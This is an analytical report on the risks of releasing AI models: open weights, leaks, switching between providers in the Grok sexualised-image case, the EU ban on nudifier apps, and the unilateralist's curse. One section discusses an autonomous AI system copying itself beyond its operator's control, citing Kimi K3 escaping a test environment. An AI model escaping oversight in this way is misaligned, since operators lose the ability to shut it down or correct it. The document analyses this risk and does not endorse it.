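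Moonshot's decision did not change other developers' training data. The benefit lasts only until one of them publishes a model that scores above 85.7%, which it can do without asking Moonshot. Özcan and colleagues described the same problem in July 2025, observing that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

Users of K3.1 Pro are not bound by the filter either. The version that scored 90.5% started from the same base, which suggests that someone with suitable security data could train much of the missing ability back in. This would be harder than removing refusals because it requires good data, expertise and enough hardware to train a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, so the filter is likely to hold back more attackers than refusal training does. But as with refusals, if one capable group published its retrained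 version, the restored ability would be available to everyone.

### When releases add up

One release makes nearly all of the potential harm possible when the published model can do an entire harmful task, attackers can afford to run or rent it, and they would gain little from doing the task better. A later model with the same ability then gives them nothing new. If any of these conditions fails, a second release can add harm even though the first model remains available.

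Models with similar overall scores can be good at different things. CAISI tested gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on two sets of hacking tasks.

| | CVE-Bench | Cybench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 45.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| The better model for each test | 50.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

An attacker with both models can use the better one for each kind of task and average 50, more than either model achieves alone. The gain could be larger in an attack with several stages, where a model used alone would fail if it were too weak at any stage.

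The hardware a model needs also matters. A model that scores no higher than Kimi K3 but runs on one processor would be useful to many people who cannot run K3 themselves and do not want a hosting company to see what they do. Its release could do more damage than K3's without raising the best open score. Adoption also varies widely. CAISI found that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had at the same age. Two open models of comparable ability can therefore reach very different numbers of people, although downloads do not measure misuse.

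Successive releases can raise open capability in steps. Let *a* be the score of the best open model on some task before a release and *b* the score of the new model. Under a best-shot rule, the release adds *b* − *a* if the new model is better and nothing if it is not. Over a series of releases, these steps add up to the whole rise in open capability, and every developer that set a new record contributed part of it. The best model alone determines open capability at any one moment, but the rise over a year of steady improvement looks more like a sum of developers' contributions.

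A single developer's restraint is therefore worth most when its model would be the first to make a new kind of attack possible. In other cases, the model would be one step in a series, and the value of restraint depends on how large that step is and how soon someone else takes it.

### Leaks and theft

Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a language model called Llama and offered the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. By 3 March, a week later, someone had leaked them to the public. Björkegren recounts that Meta at first fought to take down the leaked copies. On 18 July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

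The risk of a leak depends on the number of holders, not the number of developers, because everyone who has a copy of the weights can leak them, carelessly or on purpose. Two similar-sounding forms of restricted access can therefore carry very different risks. If a developer sends its weights to 100 approved users and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If the same 100 people use the model on the developer's servers, they never have the weights, and only the developer and the companies that run its servers have to keep them secure.

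Leaks and theft also mean that joint restraint can fail even when no developer defects. If five developers all intend to withhold a dangerous model permanently, and each has a 3% chance per year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one loses them is 14% in the first year and 37% over three years. The 3% is illustrative, since companies rarely disclose how well their defences work. As in Varian's model of reliability, the developer that takes the least care limits everyone's safety. A cautious developer can make its own weights almost impossible to steal, but the public is still exposed if a thief can get a similar model from a competitor with weaker defences. The cautious developer's precautions matter more when its model is well ahead of the others, because then there is no similar model to steal elsewhere.

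The effect of stealing model weights depends on what the thief does with them. Posting them online has the same effect as a deliberate release. A government that steals them for its own intelligence service has good reason to keep them secret, and if it does, only its own targets face a new danger. A second government that steals the same weights adds a second attacker, so the danger grows with each such theft until one of the thieves publishes the weights or loses control of them.

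A stolen version of a model may be more dangerous than anything its developer would publish. OpenAI made copies of gpt-oss-120b with the refusals removed and the biological skills improved, and did not release them. Moonshot trained an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5% of its hacking tasks. Developers need such versions to find out what an attacker could do or how well a filter works, but they have to protect the files for as long as they keep them. If someone stole Moonshot's unfiltered version and posted it, the filter in the official release would no longer matter.

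An outsider can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation. Forkast reports that Anthropic has publicly complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation produces an imitation rather than an exact copy, and the provider can block accounts once it detects them. Even so, a developer that never loses its weights may find some of its model's abilities in a competitor's model, and the competitor is free to publish that model's weights.

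## Offering hazardous features in hosted products

Most people use AI through products that run on a provider's servers, and some of these products have features that people can use to harm others, such as the ability to edit photographs of strangers. The provider keeps control of such a feature, as it could not with published weights. The harm also grows with use, because each abusive request injures someone.

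One permissive provider cancels out other providers' refusals only if the people they turn away go to it instead.

### How many misusers switch

Take the harm that would occur if every provider offered the feature, and call it 100%. Now suppose that all providers but one refuse. Let *m* be the permissive provider's share of would-be misusers, and *s* the fraction of the others who switch to it. If each misuser does the same amount of harm, then

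harm share = m + s(1 − m)

With *m* = 10% and *s* = 20%, the permissive provider's own users account for 10% of the potential harm and the switchers for another 18%, so 28% remains. With *s* = 90%, 91% remains.

| | s = 0 | s = 20% | s = 50% | s = 90% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1% | 1% | 21% | 51% | 90% | 100% |
| m = 10% | 10% | 28% | 55% | 91% | 100% |
| m = 40% | 40% | 52% | 70% | 94% | 100% |

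Harm follows the summation rule if no users switch providers, and each provider is then responsible only for harm caused by its own users. If everybody switches, harm follows the best-shot rule, and a single permissive provider can undo all the refusals, however small it is. Its size already matters little when *s* is high.

By the same reasoning, a provider with 30% of the would-be misusers prevents 24% of the potential harm by refusing if *s* is 20%, but only 3% if *s* is 90%. Both figures assume that someone else remains permissive.

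Switching also determines how much the number of providers matters. If each of N providers independently has a probability *p* of being permissive, the expected harm share is (1 − s)p + s[1 − (1 − p)^N]. With *p* = 10% and *s* = 20%, increasing the number of providers from five to 20 raises this share from 16% to 26%. With *s* = 90%, the same increase raises it from 38% to 80%.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

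The best-documented test of these ideas is the wave of sexualised images that people made in the winter of 2025–26 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. TechSpot reports that xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. In December it added image editing to the version of Grok on Musk's social network X. A user could now reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result appeared publicly under the original post. One public reply on X did what used to take four steps, which *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists as finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else.

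Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of all the images it posted. Oh's hourly rate would give about 1.4 million images over nine days.

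The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a higher estimate of about 3 million, including some 23,000 images of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center took a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. It counted men as well as women, and it did not look at the prompts or establish whether the people shown had consented. Some had, as Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention. The totals therefore overstate the number of non-consensual images by an unknown amount, though even a small fraction of 3 million would be a large number.

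Other large providers restricted such images, but imperfectly. A Wired investigation cited by Indicator found that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make non-consensual sexualised images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request and exchange such material, and found only a few cases in which someone had tricked a general-purpose service with content restrictions into producing it.

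### How X and governments responded

X at first said it would punish users who made illegal content. On 9 January it limited image editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers, who could still use it to undress people in images. Grok's website went on producing graphic images for free, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026). On 14 January X added technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothing, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still allowed it. Someone who already uses Grok can move from X to the website or the app with almost no effort. Within one company, then, *s* is probably close to 1, and the least restricted version of the product largely determines what users can do.

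Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations before the end of January. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok. Some national bans ended after xAI introduced safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

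The restrictions came about two weeks after the surge began, and they applied only to new images. In late March, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, could still find sexualised images on X that Grok had made in December.

Two studies disagree about how well the restrictions worked. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks around New Year. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Fontana and colleagues examined the images Grok generated and found that it was still complying with some requests. They collected public conversations from 19 February to 27 March and analysed about 50,000 in which Grok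 had generated an image. In roughly 3% of them, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one.

The Center's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% don't show that the rate fell, because they measure different things. The Center counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, and they have no data from before the restrictions. Their direct check of images is better evidence that abuse continued than a count of requests is. The fall in requests is good evidence that far fewer people were trying to make such images.

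### Did users move between providers?

No study has followed individual users from one provider to another, so nobody has measured *s* directly. The evidence suggests it was low for casual users and high for determined ones.

Before Grok, many websites already offered to undress people in photographs. Ten leading "nudify" sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later identified 181 such sites, with over 40 million unique monthly visitors combined. If *s* had been close to 1, nearly everyone interested would already have been using these sites, and another permissive product would have changed little. But Grok's total image output rose to about 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, from around 312,000 before that, according to a New York Times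 analysis cited in Particle.news' *Independent Analyses Find Grok Generated Up to 3 Million Sexualized Deepfakes*. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform.

This also shows a weakness in the formula, which treats the number of would-be misusers as fixed. Many of the people who joined in on X around New Year were probably following a trend and would never have looked for a nudify site. A product's design can create misusers as well as attract them from elsewhere. General market share is also a poor proxy for *m*. Grok's website had an estimated 3.5% of web traffic to generative AI services in mid-January, according to Aigazine's *Grok Jumps to 3.5% Market Share, Overtakes DeepSeek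 in AI Traffic Race*, yet Grok was responsible for a far larger share of this kind of abuse.

Some users did ask about alternatives. Patane, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a study for the research firm Graphika, describes X users who responded to undressed images by asking Grok which app was best at making them. Grok named specific services and linked to their websites. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted a tool for themselves or were advertising one. The Institute's traffic figures cannot show whether visits rose after X tightened its rules, because they are averages and totals for the whole winter.

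The closest thing to a measurement of switching comes from forums where people share such images. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for them, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied subsequent activity on three other sites. For each site they built a comparison from sections for other pornography, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the events. Afterwards, the deepfake section on one site received about 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, a request board on 4chan about 3,294 more, and the section for AI-generated images on the third site about 103 more.

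The increases are consistent with people moving from MrDeepfakes, but they don't prove it. On the first site, the rise began in mid-March, before either event. Growing interest in AI-generated pornography could also have produced some of the gap, because the comparison sections would not show it. Since nobody knows how many MrDeepfakes users stopped, we can't calculate *s* from the study.

The people most likely to switch may also do the most harm. Fontana and colleagues traced their confirmed cases to 839 users. The 170 who appeared more than once, 20% of the users, accounted for 56% of the cases. If 90% of repeat users but only 10% of the others would switch when their provider refused, 26% of users would switch and take 55% of the harm with them. For a permissive provider with *m* = 10%, the remaining harm would be 59%, rather than the 34% calculated from the share of users who switch.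 But because the harm is concentrated among few users, monitoring is also more effective. Nine accounts produced a fifth of the cases, and X could have suspended them, although their owners might have opened new ones.

The most committed users don't need a hosted provider. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, the openly available Stable Diffusion models had produced 42% of the fully synthetic images, and Wan, another open model, had produced two-thirds of the videos. Members also shared versions of open models modified to make sexual images, nearly all through one archive site. Of those versions, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. These users would keep their tools even if every hosted provider refused, but most of Grok's users in January had neither the skill nor the patience to use them.

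### The European ban

The European Union responded by legally requiring refusal. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the measure directly to the outrage over Grok. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, and the ban became law in July as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, almost 11 months after X introduced its own restrictions.

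The EU AI Act's ban has two parts, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell, deploy or use such systems in the EU. General-purpose products can also fall under the ban, since the agreed text extends to systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures against such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Kitson (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

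Many of the images that caused the outrage may fall outside the wording, because a picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show intimate parts or explicit activity. Of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed as abusive, 54% involved a change into a sexualised outfit and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, with some overlap. How authorities treat the milder edits will depend partly on the Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

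A large company with European revenue has good reason to comply, but small anonymous websites have less. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but these sites will be hard to police. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that groups of them share operators and hosting, and that some route what look like card payments through cryptocurrency services.

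Authorities can also make the remaining sites harder to find, which would reduce *s* even if the sites stayed open. The European Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep users from reaching nudify apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. In the Institute's data, about 25% of visits to the ten largest sites came from unpaid search results and 16% from links on other websites, but 52% came from people who went directly to the address. Removing the sites from search results would therefore mainly deter newcomers, since regular visitors already know the address.

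### A system that escapes its operator

Switching matters for sexualised images because each misuser has to find a willing provider, but some hazards of hosted models don't require a misuser. If an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision copied itself to computers outside its operator's control, and could do severe damage from there, people who had never used the operator's products would suffer along with its customers. The formula would not apply, because one deployment could cause the whole harm even with *m* close to zero and *s* equal to zero. As with releases of weights, the chance of at least one such accident would rise with the number of operators.

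Heavier use raises the chance of an escape but not the size of the harm that follows. If each session carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk, a provider running a million sessions a day would have a 31% chance of an escape within a year. At 10,000 sessions a day, the chance would be about 0.4%. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, so real sessions are not independent. An escape might happen in the first week or not for years, depending on how flawed the model is.

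An operator loses the usual advantages of hosting, such as being able to switch the model off, once a copy escapes and runs elsewhere. It is then in much the same position as a developer that has published its model's weights. Withholding a product from the public does not eliminate the risk either, because the developer's staff may give the same model long autonomous tasks. Joint restraint by developers would therefore have to cover internal use, which outsiders can rarely see.

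The evidence on this hazard is indirect. Kimi K3's escape from its test environment shows that a model can cross a boundary its operators meant to enforce while pursuing an ordinary task, but this falls well short of copying itself or resisting shutdown. An escaping system would also need skills like those K3 showed in the simulated network attack, but the testers had told K3 to attack, so that result is evidence of ability rather than a tendency to escape.

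Hardware is an obstacle to escape for the largest models. A working copy of K3 would occupy so many processors that their owner might notice the load. A smaller model such as gpt-oss-120b would be easier to hide but is less capable. How much one deployment could endanger everyone depends on whether an escaped system could keep obtaining hardware while its former operator, hosting companies and governments tried to cut it off. If they could reliably cut it off within hours, an escape would be a serious but local accident. Otherwise, the least careful operator would determine the risk for everyone, however few customers it had.

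## When well-meaning developers misjudge: the unilateralist's curse

A careful, well-meaning developer may want the same outcome as its competitors and run similar tests, yet cause a shared harm by misreading the results. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when members of a group share a goal and any of them can act alone, the group takes harmful steps too often, even if no member is biased towards acting.

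The European rabbit in Australia is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Many people could have introduced it to the wild. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and it made no difference that everyone else who could have imported them had held back.

### How honest errors combine

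Suppose N actors can each take some step, such as publishing a model's weights. Let V* be the step's true net value to everyone, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. No actor observes V*, so each estimates it, with an error that is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the others' errors. Each actor takes the step if its own estimate is positive. One actor taking the step is enough to produce V*, no matter which actor it is.

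If V* is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake only when its error is larger than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. One actor then holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is the earlier formula for N independent developers, with *p* now the chance of an honest mistake. In the standard example, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* = −1. Since F(1) is about 0.84, a single actor errs about 16% of the time.

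| True value of the step | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* = −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| V* = −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| V* = −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 21% |
| V* = −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The curse is weak when the harm is obvious. If V* = −3, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is less than 1%, because errors large enough to hide so much harm are rare. If V* = −0.5, at least one usually goes ahead, but the step does less damage. Multiplying the five-actor chances by the harm gives average losses of 0.42, 0.58, 0.22 and 0.02 for the four rows, so the moderately bad step (V* = −1) has the largest average loss.

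Better evidence makes a harm more obvious, because V* is the harm relative to the size of the errors. If better tests halved every error, a step with V* = −1 would be as easy to judge as one with V* = −2 is now, and the risk with five developers would fall from 58% to 11%. Cutting the number of developers from five to four would only reduce it to 50%. Tests are still poor at showing that a dangerous capability is absent, so even a very harmful release may look borderline to the people deciding on it.

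Extra actors help when a step is beneficial. If V* = +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but with five actors the benefit is lost only if all of them misjudge, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

### Five ways to use the same estimates

Economists already knew of a similar problem in auctions, called the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win, and so often overpays. With the bell-curve errors above, the higher of two estimates is on average 0.56 above the true value, the highest of five 1.16 and the highest of ten 1.54. If five developers consider a step with V* = −1, their highest estimate will therefore average about +0.16. Bidders want something valuable for themselves, while the actors in the unilateralist's curse want what is best for everyone, but in both cases the most optimistic person decides the outcome.

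Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, reaches a much more encouraging result about the same kind of group. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. In the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the group's most optimistic member rather than on its middle.

The opposite problem arises when any one actor can block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Armstrong's (2012) *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* describes unanimity as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic member decides.

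Five developers with the same estimates can thus get very different results, depending on how they combine them.

| Rule | A harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | A good step (V* = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| All must consent | 0.01% | 58% |

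Giving every developer a veto over releases would nearly eliminate mistaken releases of this kind, but it would also block most of the good ones. Similarly, if a joint safety measure works only when all five developers adopt it, one developer that wrongly thinks it worthless can stop it.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who want to serve the common good and know that others could also take or block an action alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. They can deliberate together, adjust their own beliefs, or defer to the group in how they act.

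Deliberating together means sharing data and reasoning before anyone decides. The row for averaged estimates suggests that this would be the best approach if it were always possible. But the actors may not know who else faces the decision, and they may still disagree after hearing all the evidence. Sharing can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers may help people do it. Summary scores are safer to share. For example, the British and American institutes' scores for Kimi K3 gave every developer the same measurements.

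An actor that cannot consult the others can still adjust its estimate of the step's value. Its own choice matters only if nobody else acts, so it should make that estimate on the assumption that everyone else has judged the evidence unfavourable. Experienced bidders make a similar adjustment when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

Suppose that V* follows the same bell curve as the errors, centered on 0. A lone actor should then act on any estimate above 0. The best threshold rises to 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. In the two-actor case, if one actor sees exactly 0.54 and supposes that the other has held back, the other's estimate must be below 0.54, and on average it is about −0.54. The two estimates cancel out, so the actor should be indifferent between acting and holding back.

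At that threshold, the chance that at least one of four actors takes a step with V* = −1 falls from 50% to 9%. But the chance that none of them takes a mildly good step, with V* = +0.5, rises from 1% to 23%. To calculate the threshold, the actors must know roughly how many others face the choice and how reliable everyone's evidence is. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations.

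*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses the same reasoning to object that the original result, though correct, holds only for naive actors. In its version, several scientists each decide whether to write up a discovery that may be dangerous, and each has an independent hint about whether publication would be good. A scientist with a favourable hint may reason that her choice matters only if all the others stay silent, in which case their hints must have been unfavourable, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, she learns nothing from the others' silence and should trust her hint after all. In the essay's equilibrium, each scientist with a favourable hint publishes only with some probability, which falls as the group grows.

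Suppose publication is equally likely to be good or bad, mistakes in either direction cost the same, and each hint is right 75% of the time. The chance that someone publishes when it would be harmful is then:

| Number of scientists | Each follows her own hint | Equilibrium | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 2% |

Rational caution keeps the risk from growing as the group gets larger, but the risk remains far higher than under a vote. Better incentives would not help here. Armstrong proved in 2012 that if identical actors who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, none can improve the result by changing only its own strategy. The problem is that they lack information about one another, some of which a vote supplies.

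### Deferring without agreeing

Under the third approach, actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, reduces the risk to that of a single actor. But people are unlikely to accept that rule, and it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement.

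Actors could instead follow existing laws and customs. After two studies that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse. When actors are in different countries, deferring to national law recreates the curse among governments, because the government with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. Groups can also create a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced broad agreement on guidelines.

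Majority voting is familiar and resistant to extreme opinions. If the actors cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority to approve. This still helps when their predictions are imperfect, as long as the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

Any vote, real or imagined, requires deciding who should take part. If only developers with exploit-capable models voted on releasing them, the software users who would suffer the attacks would have no say. The vote would also exclude any laboratory that had avoided building such a model because it thought the capability too dangerous, which would tilt the result towards release. A developer that means to publish whatever the result should arguably be excluded, because it would influence the others without accepting any limit on itself. But excluding that developer would not stop it from publishing,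 and under a best-shot rule for harm, its release alone would make the vote pointless.

### Mavericks and institutions

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, since scientists and dissidents have often done good by acting against the judgement of their peers. The paper's main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the wishes of most people with access to them. An earlier version, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, goes further and calls it embarrassing that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

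They offer several replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. A hypothetical vote on whether Ellsberg should leak the Pentagon Papers could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted him to do it. Humanity may also have been lucky, since centuries of discoveries may amount to a single gamble on science that happened to turn out well. Or past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by offsetting that deference.

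The last two replies have opposite implications. If humanity was merely lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse offsets an excess of deference that still exists, removing only the curse would make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this deference has weakened, at least in science, where prizes now go to original work that comes first. It seems to have weakened among AI companies too, since they compete to be first with new models.

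*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform, whether from loyalty or fear of punishment, is as strong as ever, and that finding a better way of doing things is hard anyway. Its examples of beneficial lone action include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. However, Tubman and Schindler acted against people with different goals, while the model concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it. A comment on the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg.

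The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but adds that people there already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The first claim does not fit AI models that can hack, since well-informed people still disagree about whether releasing GLM-5.3 did more harm than good. The historical record also consists largely of ideas, which later generations could test and reject, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights.

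Another comment on the essay raises the danger of conformity. A group's judgement is valuable only if its members think independently, and pressure against acting alone can easily become pressure against disagreeing. Developers can avoid this by deferring to the group only in their actions, provided that they can publish dissenting assessments without suffering for it.

Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* and asks where it matters in practice. Society already has institutions that catch many individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to detect such problems. Entrepreneurs likewise pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed.

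Armstrong thinks the curse remains serious in three areas: rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Society has little experience of rare disasters, so assessments of them rely heavily on theoretical models and differ widely. In Bostrom and colleagues' terms, these assessments have larger errors. In 2016 Armstrong placed future AI, but not the AI of that time, in all three areas.

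The curse is milder for hosted access than for published weights because the provider can still correct a mistake, as in a drug trial. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

### Developers who read the same evaluations

The figures so far are for independent errors, but developers use many of the same benchmarks and read the same outside evaluations. Suppose each developer's error has two parts of equal variance, one shared by all developers and one specific to that developer. For five developers and a step with V* = −1, the results change as follows.

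| | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer favours the step | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| A majority favours it | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Shared evidence weakens the curse, because the most optimistic developer is less of an outlier. It also makes voting less useful, since a majority cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes.

Developers would do best to run their own tests and then pool the results. If they all rely on a single evaluation, they may agree only because they have made the same mistake. A vote would help most when different teams had tested the model with different methods.

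Shared errors can also be biased. If a common testing method makes every release look 1 unit better than it is, a release with V* = −1 looks neutral on average. Each developer then has a 50% chance of going ahead, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will. As Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 version, this problem differs from the curse because even a lone developer would often be wrong. A majority vote would not correct the bias.

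### Commercial motives

The model leaves out private gain. A developer that profits from a release may go ahead even if it estimates a small loss for everyone else. Suppose a developer releases whenever its estimate plus a private benefit *b* is positive. If V* = −1 and *b* = 0.5 for all five developers, the chance of a release rises from 58% to 84%. If only one of the five has a private benefit, with *b* = 1, the chance is 75%.

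Closed developers may have the opposite incentive. They sell access to their models and would lose customers to a free competitor. If four of the five have *b* = −1 and the other has *b* = +1, the chance of a release is 54%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the developer that profits. The other four's restraint is then weak evidence about the danger, because commercial interest alone might explain it.

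The dispute that followed Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell judgement from self-interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights help public institutions, hospitals and small businesses, and that competition keeps AI's gains widely shared. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. It replied that it had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

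Each of these positions could be sincere, but each also suits the company that holds it. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate and hidden its complexities. The principle of conformity is meant for people acting for the common good, so it gives a developer that knowingly puts profit first no reason to hold back. It could still help a developer that hasn't noticed its commercial interests biasing its judgement, because the views of parties with less to gain would help correct that bias.

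Conformity among companies can also harm the public. The 2013 version of the paper describes mafia bosses who run a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. If they believed they served the common good and deferred to one another, the cartel would last longer, harming everyone else. An agreement among leading AI companies to withhold models might protect the public, or it might just keep their prices high. Giving independent evaluators and software users a say would make the agreement less likely to serve only the companies.

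### What the model predicts about a release

The unilateralist's curse model applies best when a few developers broadly agree on what would be a good outcome, have similar AI models, and must each decide whether to be the first to publish the weights. It predicts that most mistaken releases will be of AI models whose danger was hard to judge, and that such mistakes will become more likely as more developers reach the same capability or reconsider an earlier decision to hold back. It also predicts that the first developer to publish will usually be the one with the most favorable view of publishing.

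We cannot tell from the model whether a particular release was a mistake. Suppose that half of all possible steps have V* = +1 and the other half V* = −1, and that five developers judge them independently. If we know only that someone acted, the chance that the step was harmful is 37%. If we also know that the other four considered it and declined on the merits, the chance is over 99%. The opinions of developers that did not release are therefore very informative, but only if those opinions are independent and sincere.

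In practice, outsiders seldom know what other developers think of a release. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, some competitors may have thought the release harmful, while others may have approved of it but preferred to sell access to their own models. Some disagreements also reflect different priorities rather than errors. A developer that cares more about giving small security teams good tools than about the added risk of attacks may understand the facts well, in which case better evaluations would not change its mind.

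The step's value, V*, is also fixed in the model, but in practice it may rise to zero or above once an equivalent AI system is public. The curse is therefore strongest for the first release at each new level of capability.

### How people behave in experiments

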